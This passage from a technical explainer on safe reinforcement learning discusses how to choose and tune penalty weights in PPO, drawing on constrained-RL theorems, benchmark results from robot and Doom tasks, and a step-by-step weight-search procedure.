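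They expect such ties to be widespread. An unconstrained problem always has a deterministic optimal policy, but many constrained problems have only randomized solutions. In those constrained problems, at least two different policies must tie at λ*. This argument doesn't show how much a tie would matter on a particular robot, where the trade-off may be so finely graded that some weight brings the cost close to the limit. But the monitoring task shows that a search over weights can fail however long it runs. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues avoid this problem by continuing to change the weights while the trained controller runs.

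### When the robot can avoid failure altogether

The case for a fixed penalty is much stronger when the cost limit is zero and the machine can meet it. Suppose the example had a fourth behavior, spotless, with a return of 6 and no cost. Only spotless would meet the limit, and mixing in any other behavior would break it. Spotless would also have the highest penalized return at every β above 0.8, so the designer would only need to set β above that threshold, not at a particular value.

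A fixed penalty can replace a constraint only if β has a finite threshold, and some trade-offs between return and cost have none. If the best return achievable at cost C were 6√C, the return gained per unit of cost would grow without bound as C approached zero, so no finite β would push the cost to zero. Two sets of theorems give conditions that rule this out.

Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, start from the example of a car approaching a pedestrian. Above a certain speed the car can't stop in time even if it brakes at once, so it is already in an irrecoverable state before it hits anyone. They assume that the same action in the same state always has the same result, and that once a violation has become unavoidable it follows within some number of steps H*. For the car, H* depends on how long it takes to stop. In their version of the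 problem, a violation is permanent and brings a reward of −C at every later step. If ordinary rewards lie between r_min and r_max, it is enough to choose

C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H* − r_max

In the proof, an unsafe action earns at most r_max per step for H* steps before the penalty of C begins, while a safe action leads to at least r_min per step forever. The formula makes the discounted total smaller for the unsafe action, so the optimal policy always takes a safe action when one exists.

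With rewards between 0 and 1 per step and γ = 0.99, the formula gives:

| Longest delay before failure (H*) | Required charge per step (C) | Equivalent single charge at failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 0.11 | 11 |
| 100 steps | 1.7 | 173 |
| 500 steps | 151 | about 15,100 |

The required charge grows exponentially with the delay, because discounting shrinks a penalty that lies far ahead.

*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves a closely related result for a single penalty at the moment of failure. The result also assumes predictable dynamics, bounded rewards and a maximum time to failure, and the machine must start in a state from which it can avoid failure forever. If the penalty is above a finite threshold, every optimal controller is safe and earns the highest return of any safe controller. In theory, a penalty far above the threshold does no harm, because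 it lowers only the value of states from which failure is unavoidable. An optimal controller that starts in a safe state never incurs it.

The threshold depends heavily on the rest of the reward. Massiani and colleagues computed it for a simplified satellite that must neither crash nor drift out of radio range. When the only reward was 1 for being at the target orbit, any penalty above zero was enough. When they rewarded the satellite for being near the right distance regardless of its speed, the threshold was 111, because a satellite on its way to a crash could still collect reward. When the reward instead penalized high speed and thruster use, the threshold was 136. They also recommend that if one unrecoverable state leads to another, the penalty should apply to the earlier one. For a walking robot, that could mean penalizing a tilt beyond recovery rather than hitting the ground.

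The result depends on the limit being exactly zero. Massiani and colleagues show this with a machine that can either stay put for no reward or fail for a reward of 1. If the permitted discounted risk is 0.01, the best policy in their example chooses failure with probability 0.1. A penalty of 10 makes the two choices equally good, so a policy that always fails is also optimal. With a lower penalty, always failing is the best choice, and with a higher one, the best policy never fails. They conclude that penalties alone are a poor fit for tasks that allow some risk.

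Randomness in the environment causes a similar difficulty. If a gust of wind can topple the robot whatever it does, no policy has zero risk and the theorem doesn't apply. Massiani and colleagues expect their result to carry over to disturbances if some set of states remains safe under all of them. Otherwise, they expect a failure penalty to harm the solution. Thomas and colleagues sketch an extension to random dynamics, in which an action is acceptable if its lowest achievable risk of failure is below p, and any other action leads to failure within H steps with probability at least q. Their penalty formula requires q·γ^H to be greater than p, but they also remark that q can't exceed p, which would make this impossible. The extension therefore seems to need a clear, unstated gap between acceptable and unacceptable risks.

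Randomness in the controller's actions also weakens the guarantee. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) extends the penalty result to objectives that reward a policy for keeping its actions varied, a common way to encourage exploration. With these objectives, a large enough finite penalty gives safety only up to a tolerance δ, which the designer can make as small as desired but not zero. PPO usually draws a robot's commands from a bell curve, which gives every range of commands some probability, including the dangerous ones. Having the trained controller always use the command at the center of the curve removes this source of risk.

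### From the optimal policy to the trained one

All these theorems describe the best policy for a penalized reward, but PPO can settle on a policy that is far from the best. In the Doom cave, the fixed-penalty version kept jumping. Even a correct proof that the optimal policy climbs down safely would not have helped the designer there, because PPO did not find that policy.

Paternain and colleagues measured a mild version of this problem in a grid world where an agent could reach its goal by a short, unsafe bridge or a longer, safe one. When they computed the best policy exactly for each multiplier, the duality gap effectively vanished. When they took a single policy-gradient step instead, the gap shrank more slowly, and their theory guarantees only that it gets near zero. They also restricted the policy by making groups of neighboring cells share action probabilities. The gap grew as the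 groups got larger, and with the largest groups the agent couldn't learn a successful route.

Neural networks also undermine the proofs of Massiani and colleagues, which rely on the penalty lowering the value of doomed states without changing the value of safe ones. A network that learns to predict −1,000 just past the edge of a cliff will probably also lower its predictions for the safe ground beside it. Massiani and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not hold in this case, and they leave open whether any finite penalty makes a neural-network controller safe. They also warn that a very large penalty can hamper exploration and make the numerical problem badly conditioned, so the smallest sufficient penalty is preferable in practice, even though any larger one would also work in theory.

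Thomas and colleagues tested their penalty on four simulated robots. Unlike PPO, their algorithm learns a model of the robot's dynamics and uses it to simulate the next 10 steps, so it can anticipate some violations. Its returns matched or exceeded those of several methods without such a model, with a fraction of their safety violations during training, though it still had some. When they fixed C by hand, larger values led to substantially fewer violations and slower growth in reward. If the theory described training completely, any value above the threshold would have produced the same final policy, but the theory doesn't cover how quickly or safely the algorithm reaches it.

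### Choosing the weight before training

In 2019, Ray and colleagues gave the difficulty of choosing β as one of their main arguments for constraints. They objected that there is no invertible map, checkable before training, from the desired level of safety to the correct trade-off between task and hazards. Too small a penalty produces unsafe behavior, and too large a penalty may prevent the robot from learning anything. They added that even a weight that leads to a safe final policy does not ensure safety during training.

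A safety limit doesn't map directly to a penalty weight because the two are in different units. A limit of 25 unsafe steps means the same thing whatever the reward for reaching a goal, but the weight that produces 25 unsafe steps changes if the designer doubles the task reward. That weight also depends on how the robot moves and where the hazards are. Paternain and colleagues similarly find no straightforward relation between a weight and the resulting constraint value, and they think tuning the weights may be as hard as solving the learning problem itself.

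This argument depends mostly on the designer having to choose β before training. After a run, the designer can measure the cost and adjust β, so repeated trials can find a suitable weight if one exists. A larger weight never raises the cost of the optimal policy, so the direction of the adjustment is clear, at least if PPO gets close to the optimum. In the smooth example, the cost would be 36 at β = 0.5 and about 18 at β = 0.7, so the right weight must lie between them. In the three-behavior example, where no weight is suitable, the same search would find a cost of 45 below β = 0.5 and 5 above it, and never anything in between.

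In a simulator, these trials use only computing time, but on a real machine each one starts with an untrained policy and adds its own unsafe events. Starting with a large β and working downwards keeps more of the final policies within the limit, but it doesn't make the early part of each run safe.

The theorems about avoidable failure are a partial exception to the objection. If the requirement is never to fail, Thomas and colleagues' formula gives a sufficient weight, C, from the range of rewards, the discount factor and the longest delay before failure. Their algorithm recalculates C from the rewards it has seen, so nobody has to tune it by trial. But someone still has to estimate the delay, and Massiani and colleagues say that the inputs to their own formula are often hard to obtain.

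The objection about safety during training also applies to PPO-Lagrangian, which has to learn from unsafe events. It has an advantage here because it can search for the penalty weight within one run instead of several.

Finally, the argument assumes that the designer knows how much harm is acceptable but not how much reward it is worth. That is often true of injuries, where a regulator may set a maximum rate and nobody wants to say how much reward a collision is worth. It is less true of ordinary wear and breakage. If a warehouse robot occasionally knocks over a $20 vase and earns $2 per delivery, the owner knows that a vase is worth ten deliveries and has no particular limit on broken vases in mind. The penalized reward is then the real objective, and an average-cost limit would be arbitrary.

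## What happens when the penalty is too small or too large?

The robot may keep crossing hazards if the penalty weight is too small, because the reward for doing so still exceeds the penalty, or learn to stand still if the weight is too large, which avoids the penalty but earns no reward. Experiments with fixed weights have produced both results, sometimes with the same weight on different levels of one game.

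### Weights of 1 and 5 on a walking robot

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam et al., 2017) reports an early comparison on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. The robot earned reward for running in a wide circle and incurred a cost when it was outside a safe region narrower than the circle. The region had no walls. The penalty also included a learned estimate of the chance that the robot would soon leave the region, so the robot was penalized for approaching the boundary as well as for crossing it.

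"Constrained Policy Optimization" (Achiam et al., 2017) tested fixed penalty weights of 1, 5 and 50 on a robot control task. At 1, the robot maximized its reward and ran up massive costs. At 5, it minimized cost and never learned to earn any reward. If a good weight exists for this task, it probably lies between 1 and 5, and a designer who tried only powers of ten would miss it. The paper's own algorithm recalculates the weight at every update, and it kept the cost near the limit.

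These runs used TRPO, PPO's predecessor. As Schulman and colleagues describe it, TRPO maximizes the same product of probability ratio and advantage as PPO, but bounds the average KL divergence of each update instead of clipping the ratio. A penalty alters the reward in the same way for both algorithms, so PPO can fail in the same two ways. It may fail at different penalty weights, because the choice of algorithm affects the results a good deal. In one HASARD task, a method that adjusts the weight during training earned 8.99 with PPO and 0.36 with TRPO.

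A weight that works on one robot may also fail on another. According to *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018), robots that earned a lot of reward needed a larger fixed penalty to meet the constraint. On robots that earned little, the same penalties could lead to very different behavior, often far from the best available. The paper compares Ant with Swimmer, another simulated robot. If one robot could earn 1,000 units per episode and another 50, a deduction of 100 would be a tenth of the first robot's reward and twice the second's.

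### One weight on eighteen Doom settings

HASARD contains a much larger test of PPO, with six tasks in which the agent sees only the pixels on the screen. In Armament Burden, the agent carries weapons to a delivery zone and incurs a cost for overloading. In Volcanic Venture, it collects items from platforms above lava. Remedy Rush scatters health items among harmful ones, and Collateral Damage places hostile targets near bystanders. In Precipice Plunge, the agent descends a cave and loses health if it falls. In Detonator's Dilemma, it blows up barrels near bystanders.

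Each task has three levels, and the higher ones add difficulties such as faster targets, darkness or moving platforms. Tomilin and colleagues trained every method for 500 million steps with five seeds and averaged the last ten data points. The cost limit is 50 in Armament Burden, Volcanic Venture and Precipice Plunge, and 5 in the other three tasks.

The table compares fixed-penalty PPO, at its default weight of 1, with a version that adjusts the weight during training using PID control, a feedback rule from engineering. Each cell gives reward, then cost.

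| Task (limit) | Level 1, fixed | Level 1, PID | Level 2, fixed | Level 2, PID | Level 3, fixed | Level 3, PID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armament Burden (50) | 5.47 / 3.67 | 8.99 / 49.79 | 7.59 / 6.20 | 5.50 / 50.30 | 0.04 / 0.05 | 2.78 / 33.89 |
| Volcanic Venture (50) | 30.73 / 5.44 | 45.23 / 50.53 | 21.10 / 3.93 | 33.52 / 50.38 | 10.61 / 14.76 | 25.80 / 49.02 |
| Remedy Rush (5) | 28.21 / 6.75 | 38.19 / 4.90 | 0.01 / 0.03 | 32.92 / 5.15 | 0.01 / 0.02 | 13.51 / 5.14 |
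| Collateral Damage (5) | 68.71 / 24.04 | 43.27 / 5.03 | 21.86 / 8.19 | 27.23 / 5.12 | 3.93 / 1.35 | 14.51 / 4.97 |
| Precipice Plunge (50) | 237.72 / 0.69 | 231.53 / 43.91 | 162.01 / 61.19 | 162.16 / 50.77 | 15.39 / 6.64 | 54.02 / 49.57 |
| Detonator's Dilemma (5) | 27.60 / 8.45 | 26.51 / 5.25 | 40.37 / 15.56 | 20.84 / 4.92 | 49.95 / 19.79 | 20.49 / 4.87 |

With the fixed penalty weight, cost exceeded the limit in seven of the eighteen settings. In the other eleven, it was at most 30 percent of the limit. With the PID version, half of the costs were above the limit, but none by more than 5 percent.

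The fixed weight did well where safety required giving up little reward. On level 1 of the cave task, it earned more than any other method that met the limit. Ordinary PPO earned only 243 there, so a careful descent gives up almost no reward, and a wide range of weights should produce one. On level 2 of Armament Burden, the penalty even raised the original reward, from 4.24 with ordinary PPO to 7.59, probably because overloading also slows the player down.

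In Collateral Damage, reducing cost means giving up a lot of reward. On level 1, fixed-penalty PPO reached a cost of 24.04, nearly five times the limit, while the PID version and PPO-Lagrangian reached 5.03 and 5.61. Moving from the fixed-penalty policy to the PID policy would give up 25.4 units of reward to avoid 19.0 units of cost, or about 1.34 units of reward per unit of cost. With a penalty weight of 1, that move would lower the agent's penalized return, because the reward from targets more than offsets the penalty for killing bystanders.

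On level 2 of Remedy Rush, the same weight had the opposite effect. The agent collected almost nothing, good or bad, and finished with a reward of 0.01 and a cost of 0.03. The PID version finished with a reward of 32.92 and a cost of 5.15.

### A wrong price or a failed search

Fixed-penalty PPO at a weight of 1 is supposed to maximize reward minus cost, so we can use the table to check whether the poor results could be due only to a weight that was too low for Collateral Damage and too high for Remedy Rush. If another method's policy has a higher value of reward minus cost, then PPO failed to find a better policy for its own objective, and the weight alone can't explain the poor result.

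In Collateral Damage on level 1, the fixed-penalty policy scores 44.7 on this measure and the PID policy scores 38.2. PPO optimized the objective it was given, but the penalty weight was wrong. In Remedy Rush on level 2, the fixed-penalty policy scores about zero and the PID policy scores 27.8. Collecting health items was worthwhile even at the full penalty, but the fixed-penalty agent never learned to do it.

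The PID policy wins this comparison in seven of the eighteen settings, including all three levels of Remedy Rush. Some of the gaps could be due to chance, and PPO trains on discounted rewards, whereas this comparison uses undiscounted totals. Neither is likely to explain a gap of 27.8 against a policy that does nothing.

A near-zero reward does not always come from a failed search. On level 3 of Armament Burden, the fixed-penalty agent also earned almost nothing, but at a penalty weight of 1 the PID policy scores 2.78 − 33.89, or about −31, which is worse than standing still. A third policy might beat both by delivering a few light weapons at little cost, so the search may still have failed, but these results give no evidence that it did.

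Fixed-penalty PPO learned Remedy Rush on level 1 but failed on levels 2 and 3, probably because the agent meets penalties before it can earn rewards reliably. Level 1 has 30 health vials and 40 harmful items, level 2 has 20 and 60, and level 3 has 10 and 80. If a vial earns one unit and the penalty weight is 1, an untrained agent that picks up items at random loses an average of 0.14 units per item on level 1, 0.5 on level 2 and 0.78 on level 3. The darkness added on level 2 may also have contributed to the failures.

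The wheeled robot could get stuck in the same way. Suppose it has learned to drive but not to steer around hazards, so it earns 5 units of reward per episode with 60 hazard steps. Once fully trained, it would earn 20 units with 10 hazard steps.

| Behavior | Reward | Cost | Value at β = 0.5 | Value at β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand still | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Drive without steering | 5 | 60 | −25 | 2 |
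| Drive and steer | 20 | 10 | 15 | 19.5 |

At β = 0.5, driving and steering is the best of the three, so this weight would be suitable by the end of training. But PPO improves the policy in small steps, and for a robot that can't yet steer, driving less is an improvement. Once the robot barely moves, it collects neither reward nor cost, so the advantages are close to zero and the data contain almost nothing it could use to learn to steer. At β = 0.05, driving is worthwhile from the start, but the penalty is so small that cutting through the hazards may later score higher than steering around them.

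These two problems need different remedies. If the agent keeps incurring costs despite the penalty, a larger weight should help. If the agent got stuck early, the final weight may be fine and the start of training needs to change. Tomilin and colleagues have some evidence for the second remedy, though they used the PID version rather than a fixed weight. They trained one agent for 100 million steps on each level in turn and another for 300 million steps on level 3 alone. On level 3 of Remedy Rush, the first earned a reward of 18.82 and the second 6.65, both with costs below 5. Training on the levels in turn also raised the reward in Collateral Damage from 11.46 to 15.32.

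Achiam and colleagues saw a related effect when they started the weight at 1,000 and let it adjust during training. Their simplest simulated robot stayed within its limit, but its return could be substantially lower.

### Trying several weights

Tomilin and colleagues also ran fixed-penalty PPO at four weights on level 1 of each task. The average costs were:

| Task | Limit | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 2 |
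|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armament Burden | 50 | 9.09 | 1.64 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Volcanic Venture | 50 | 92.23 | 19.13 | 6.00 | 2.12 |
| Remedy Rush | 5 | 50.49 | 23.06 | 6.03 | 0.03 |
| Collateral Damage | 5 | 41.34 | 33.23 | 24.60 | 8.55 |
| Precipice Plunge | 50 | 408.35 | 399.14 | 2.29 | 1.20 |
| Detonator's Dilemma | 5 | 13.25 | 10.28 | 6.37 | 0.20 |

Cost fell with every increase in weight, as theory predicts for optimal policies, but how fast it fell varied greatly. In Remedy Rush, raising the weight from 1 to 2 reduced the cost from just above the limit to almost nothing and the reward from 18.30 to zero. The same increase in Collateral Damage left the cost well above the limit.

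The published rewards for the sweep look too high at the smaller weights. At a weight of 0.1, the reported reward on the cave task is 609.65, while ordinary PPO earned 243.42 on the same level in the main runs. A likely cause is that the software added back the full cost, instead of the weighted cost, when it recovered the original reward. That would inflate the reward by (1 − β) times the cost, where β is the weight, so the reward at a weight of 1 would be unaffected. Subtracting this amount gives 242 at both 0.1 and 0.5, close to ordinary PPO's result.

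With the corrected figures, the cave task is a case where PPO failed to find the better policy and settled on an unsafe one. At β = 0.5, jumping has a penalized return of 242 − 0.5 × 399, or about 42, while the careful descent from the main runs would have a return of about 237. Discounting may be part of the reason PPO still jumped, since a jump collects its reward at once and a long climb down collects it slowly. Either way, a high cost doesn't prove that the unsafe behavior had the best penalized return.

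In Collateral Damage, the penalty weight was no longer the main obstacle once it was raised to β = 2. The agent had a cost of 8.55 and a reward of 30.41, or about 39 after the correction. The PID policy has a higher reward and a lower cost, so it would be better at any weight.

Chance also affects the results. At a penalty weight of 1 on level 1 of Armament Burden, the main runs earned 5.47 and the sweep earned 0.13. This gap is consistent with some runs learning the task and others getting stuck.

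Tomilin and colleagues conclude that fixed-penalty PPO can reach many trade-offs with enough manual tuning but cannot satisfy a given safety budget. They tested four penalty weights per task, which is too few to show that no weight would meet the budget. In Volcanic Venture, the cost drops from 92 at β = 0.1 to 19 at β = 0.5, and a weight in between may well bring it close to the budget of 50. Their results show that the designer would have to search for a new weight for each task.

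*Formal Language Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Quint, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reports gentler changes from an older sweep. It penalized Atari-playing agents for forbidden patterns of movement, at weights from 0 to 0.01 per violation. The agents used DQN, which estimates the value of each action and picks the highest. In Breakout, a penalty of 0.001 for moving too long in one direction coincided with a drop from 13.59 to 0.45 violations per 100 steps and a rise in score from 272 to 297. The agents also received information about how close they were to a violation, so the penalty may not account for all of the improvement. In Seaquest, the largest penalty reduced violations from 9.74 to 2.71. The average score fell from 2,250 to 1,859, but this difference was smaller than the spread between runs.

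Quint and colleagues also tested PPO on simulated robots, with a wider range of penalties. They penalized Half-cheetah, a two-legged runner, for jerking a joint back and forth, and Reacher, a robot arm, for excessive motor effort. Violations are counted per episode.

| Penalty | Half-cheetah reward | Half-cheetah violations | Reacher reward | Reacher violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,459 | 80.6 | −6.28 | 0.59 |
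| Smallest | 2,055 | 73.1 | −6.55 | 0.02 |
| Second | 2,524 | 62.3 | −5.28 | 0.00 |
| Third | 1,495 | 43.3 | −8.36 | 0.00 |
| Largest | 639 | 16.7 | −13.44 | 0.00 |

For half-cheetah, a moderate penalty reduced the jerking and also improved the running, presumably because jerking wastes effort. Larger penalties reduced the jerking further, but the robot lost most of its reward.

In Reacher, the policy had already stopped violating the rule at the second penalty. A policy with no violations that is optimal at one weight is also optimal at any larger one, so in theory the reward should have stayed near −5.28. Its fall to −13.44 suggests a problem in training. However, the penalty included a shaping term for approaching a violation. Quint and colleagues re-estimated this term between episodes, so the guarantee for fixed potentials doesn't strictly apply.

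They explain such failures by noting that a penalty much larger than the reward can make the agent's policy unnecessarily cautious early on, which slows exploration. Noisy gradients may make this worse. *CSPO* (2026) warns that when penalties apply only to cost above a limit, large coefficients can increase the variance of the gradient as well as cause excessive caution. Similarly, with a large β in fixed-penalty PPO, an arm that has almost stopped breaking the rule can still receive large, erratic corrections for its few remaining violations.

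## Why is the penalty weight hard to tune, and how can it be tuned?

The right penalty weight depends on how dangerous the hazard is, but also on the units of the reward, the way the software rescales its data, the discount factor, the robot's surroundings and any other penalties in the formula. Changing any of these can make a well-chosen weight wrong, and the designer may not notice until someone measures the cost.

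### Units

If a designer doubles every reward, the penalized reward becomes

2r − β·c = 2·(r − (β/2)·c)

Doubling the reward without changing the penalty weight β has the same effect on the best policy as halving β, so restoring the old trade-off takes a weight of 2β. Rescaling the cost requires the opposite adjustment, so if the cost of an unsafe step falls from 1 to 0.1, β must be ten times as large. Designers often make such changes for reasons unrelated to safety. For example, a designer might raise the bonus for reaching a goal to speed up learning, which also weakens the penalty for hazards relative to the reward.

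Wolf, Fatkhullin and He (2026), in *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization*, tested penalty weights on a small grid world with four dangerous holes. Their agent tried to visit the grid as evenly as possible while keeping its average cost within a limit. When they cut the cost of a hole from 50 to 2, they needed larger weights to get similar results, and tried weights about 25 times as large. They conclude that the right weight is inversely proportional to the scale of the cost.

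The experiment is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its exact size. Wolf and colleagues used a simpler policy-gradient method than PPO, and their penalty is the square of the cost above the limit. Making the cost 25 times smaller makes a squared penalty about 625 times smaller, so a 25-fold increase in weight didn't fully compensate. Their method evidently tolerates a wide range of weights. In another test, raising the weight from 0.005 to 100 mainly slowed training, from about 2,200 epochs to 10,000. Their method doesn't penalize a policy within the limit, however large the weight. Fixed-penalty PPO penalizes every unsafe step, so too large a weight can reduce return as well as slow training.

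A large penalty weight λ also makes the training signal large. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) therefore divides the whole objective by 1 + λ, which bounds the size of the update and leaves the trade-off between reward and cost unchanged. For methods that adjust the weight during training, *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) proposes a way to make tuning independent of the relative scales of reward and cost. With a fixed weight, the designer has to account for those scales by hand.

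### Normalization

PPO software commonly rescales the advantages in each batch to a standard deviation of 1, so that the same learning rate works on tasks with very different rewards. If the penalty is already in the reward, there is only one set of advantages, and rescaling it doesn't change the exchange rate between reward and cost. If the software has separate reward and cost advantages and rescales each, the combined advantage is

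A_r/σ_r − β·A_c/σ_c = (1/σ_r)·[ A_r − β·(σ_r/σ_c)·A_c ]

where σ_r and σ_c are the two standard deviations. The weight that matters is β·σ_r/σ_c. With standard deviations of 4 and 0.5, a nominal weight of 1 acts as a weight of 8.

This effective weight also drifts during training, especially when unsafe events become rare. As a rough guide, a signal that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)), which is 0.3 when p is 10 percent and about 0.03 when p is 0.1 percent. If σ_r stays at 4 while p falls between these values, the effective weight for a nominal weight of 1 rises from about 13 to 127. The robot then gives up more reward even though there is less harm left to avoid. In a batch with no unsafe steps, the cost advantages consist entirely of the critic's errors, and dividing by their tiny standard deviation makes these errors as influential as a real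 signal.

*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless recommends rescaling the reward and each penalty separately before adding them. Its method adjusts the weights during training and uses GRPO, a relative of PPO that has no critic and instead compares several attempts from the same starting point. Adding the reward and penalties before rescaling makes the divisor depend on every weight, so raising one weight also changes how strongly the reward and the other penalties affect the update. With separate rescaling, agents kept to the constraints better in a grid world, a driving benchmark and a mathematical reasoning task.

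Separate rescaling doesn't preserve the original objective. This may not matter for an algorithm that keeps correcting its weights, because the weight only has to increase when cost is too high. But a fixed weight is meant to set how much reward is worth giving up to avoid a unit of cost, and rescaling the sum preserves that tradeoff within each batch. In either case, a weight tuned under one scheme is likely to be wrong under the other.

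### Discounting

Benchmarks report the plain sum of costs over an episode, but PPO trains on discounted sums. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give the conversion for a cost that is either 0 or 1:

discounted cost = (1 + γ + γ² + … + γᵀ) × rate of unsafe steps

For 1,000 steps and γ = 0.99, the sum in brackets is almost exactly 100. A limit of 25 unsafe steps in 1,000 is a rate of 0.025 per step, which corresponds to a discounted cost of 2.5 if the rate is steady. If a cost critic predicts a discounted cost of 10 at the start of an episode, a designer who compares this with the limit of 25 would think the robot is safe, even though a discounted cost of 10 corresponds to 100 unsafe steps at a steady rate.

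The conversion depends on unsafe steps occurring at a steady rate. If all 25 come at the start of the episode, their discounted cost is about 22, but if they come at the end, it is about 0.001. PPO computes an advantage at every step, so a late hazard still lowers the advantage of the actions shortly before it. But consequences several hundred steps away have almost no effect on the robot's choice of action.

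Discounting can change which penalty weight β is right. Suppose a robot can drive through 10 steps of hazard, at a cost of 1 per step, to earn 20 extra units of reward 200 steps later. Without discounting, the crossing is worthwhile at any β below 2. With γ = 0.99, the reward shrinks to 2.7 and the cost only to 9.6, so the crossing improves PPO's objective only if β is below about 0.28. A weight of 1 would therefore discourage a route that looks worthwhile in the reported, undiscounted totals. Raising γ to 0.999 would narrow the gap, but it would make returns noisier and harder to predict, and the designer would have to tune β again.

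Roy and colleagues check the requirement against an average of recent costs that weights every step equally, and use discounting only to train the critics.

### New surroundings, new limits

The right weight is the extra return that one more unit of cost would allow at the limit, so anything that changes this trade-off changes the weight. In the earlier smooth example, the best return at cost C was 6√C, and a weight of 0.6 gave a cost of 25. Tightening the limit to 9 would raise the right weight to 1. If the hazards became denser, so that reaching any given return took twice as many unsafe steps, the right weight for a limit of 25 would fall to 0.42, because each extra unsafe step would add less return. Keeping the old weight of 0.6 would then give a cost of 12.5 and a return of 15, even though a return of 21 was possible within the limit.

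In HASARD, a single weight was too small for some tasks and levels and too large for others. Methods that adjust the weight still need to find a good value. *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez et al., 2025) states that the effectiveness of these methods depends crucially on the multiplier.

When layouts vary from episode to episode, a single penalty weight can work for all of them if the cost limit applies to the average over layouts. The robot then incurs more cost in layouts where hazards block a lot of reward and less where hazards are easy to avoid. If the limit applies to each layout separately, the robot may exceed it in difficult layouts, and each layout may need its own weight.

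Another option is to change the weight after training. In *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026) trained a network to imitate a cautious teacher, then tested it on tasks with unfamiliar hazard layouts or hidden speed limits. During testing, they used a multiplier to make actions with a high predicted cost less likely, raising it after each episode that exceeded the cost budget and lowering it after each that stayed under. Compared with the same approach without the multiplier, this reduced the average cost in all five environments but also reduced the final return in four. The method still needs an upper bound on the multiplier, which Kwon and colleagues set separately for each environment.

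### Several penalties

With more than one penalty, the designer has to find a combination of weights. Roy and colleagues measured how quickly this search becomes impractical as penalties are added. Their agent had to reach a goal in a small arena while meeting up to three other requirements: looking at a marker 90 percent of the time, staying out of lava 99 percent of the time, and keeping its energy above zero 99 percent of the time. They tried seven values for each weight, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward, and trained an agent for 3 million steps on every combination.

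| Requirements | Training runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | 7 | All met the requirement, and many also did well at the task |
| Marker and lava | 49 | 2 met both requirements and did well at the task |
| Marker, lava and energy | 343 | None met all three and did well at the task |

The two successful pairs of weights were 0.1 with 2 and 0.25 with 1, so the designer had to get both their ratio and their size right.

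These agents used soft actor-critic, an algorithm that reuses old data and rewards varied actions, so the success rates might differ for PPO. A good combination may still exist despite the 343 failures, because each combination had only one short run, while the later experiments with five requirements lasted 10 million steps. Even with learned multipliers, the agent at first met all five requirements but didn't learn to reach the goal. It succeeded only after Roy and colleagues added a requirement that it reach the goal in 99 percent of episodes. Part of the difficulty was therefore exploration, which a finer grid of weights may not solve.

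The number of combinations in a grid search grows exponentially with the number of penalty weights, whichever algorithm is trained. Seven values for each of five weights make 16,807 combinations. Tuning one weight at a time takes far fewer runs, but the penalties interact. For example, a robot that learns to go around lava travels further and uses more energy, so the energy weight may need to change too.

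If the harms can be measured in the same unit, such as dollars, the designer can combine them into one cost before training. For example, if a broken vase costs $20 and a scratched wall $5, setting their costs at 4 and 1 leaves only one weight to tune. This doesn't work if each harm has its own limit, because the robot could break too many vases and still keep the combined cost low by scratching fewer walls.

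### A procedure for one weight

Before searching for β, the designer should fix everything that affects its meaning, including the reward, the cost, the discount factor, the normalization and the episode length. The designer should then train ordinary PPO a few times and record its return and cost. Roy and colleagues describe earlier researchers who did this to learn the typical range of costs before choosing limits.

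These runs also provide a scale for the weight. If ordinary PPO earns a return of 20 at a cost of 60, a weight of 20/60, or about 0.33, would make the penalty equal to the return. The search can start with 0.03, 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3, 10 and 30 times this value. A logarithmic grid is useful because the designer may not know even the order of magnitude of the right weight. An evenly spaced grid over the same range would put almost all its points near the top.

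The designer should then plot return against cost with a separate point for each run, because an average can hide that some runs got stuck while others learned the task. A run with both a lower return and a higher cost than another would be worse at any weight, so it needs better training. If the cost crosses the limit smoothly as the weight grows, the designer can try more weights between the two whose costs fall on either side of the limit. For instance, if a weight of 0.3 gives a cost of 48 and a weight of 1 gives a cost of 12, the next weights to try are 0.38, 0.49, 0.62 and 0.79.

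Sometimes the cost jumps across the limit no matter how fine the grid of penalty weights is, as in the three-behavior example, so more runs won't help. The designer can then choose the safer of the two policies on either side of the jump or, if only the average cost matters, pick one of them at random before each episode.

The last step is to train again at the chosen weight with fresh seeds, because that weight may have done well in the search by luck. Suppose four weights all have a true average cost of 27, just over the limit of 25, and the standard deviation between single runs is 6. With five seeds per weight, each weight has a 23 percent chance of averaging below 25, and the chance that at least one of the four appears to meet the limit is about 64 percent.

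A modest budget might look like this:

| Stage | Weights | Seeds per weight | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 1 (β = 0) | 3 | 3 |
| Coarse grid | 7 | 3 | 21 |
| Refined grid | 4 | 5 | 20 |
| Confirmation | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | | | 54 |

The right number of seeds depends on how much the runs vary. The search's 54 runs take 540 million steps at 10 million steps each, the length Ray and colleagues used for their wheeled robots, and 27 billion at HASARD's 500 million each. With two separate penalties and the same grid for each, the search takes 240 runs. If the confirmation runs exceed the limit, the designer has to try a larger weight and confirm again.

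### Raising the weight gradually

No constant weight works well if the final weight is right but stops the robot from learning the task in the first place. The designer can then start with a small weight and increase it, for example in a straight line over the first K updates:

βₖ = β_final · min(1, k/K)

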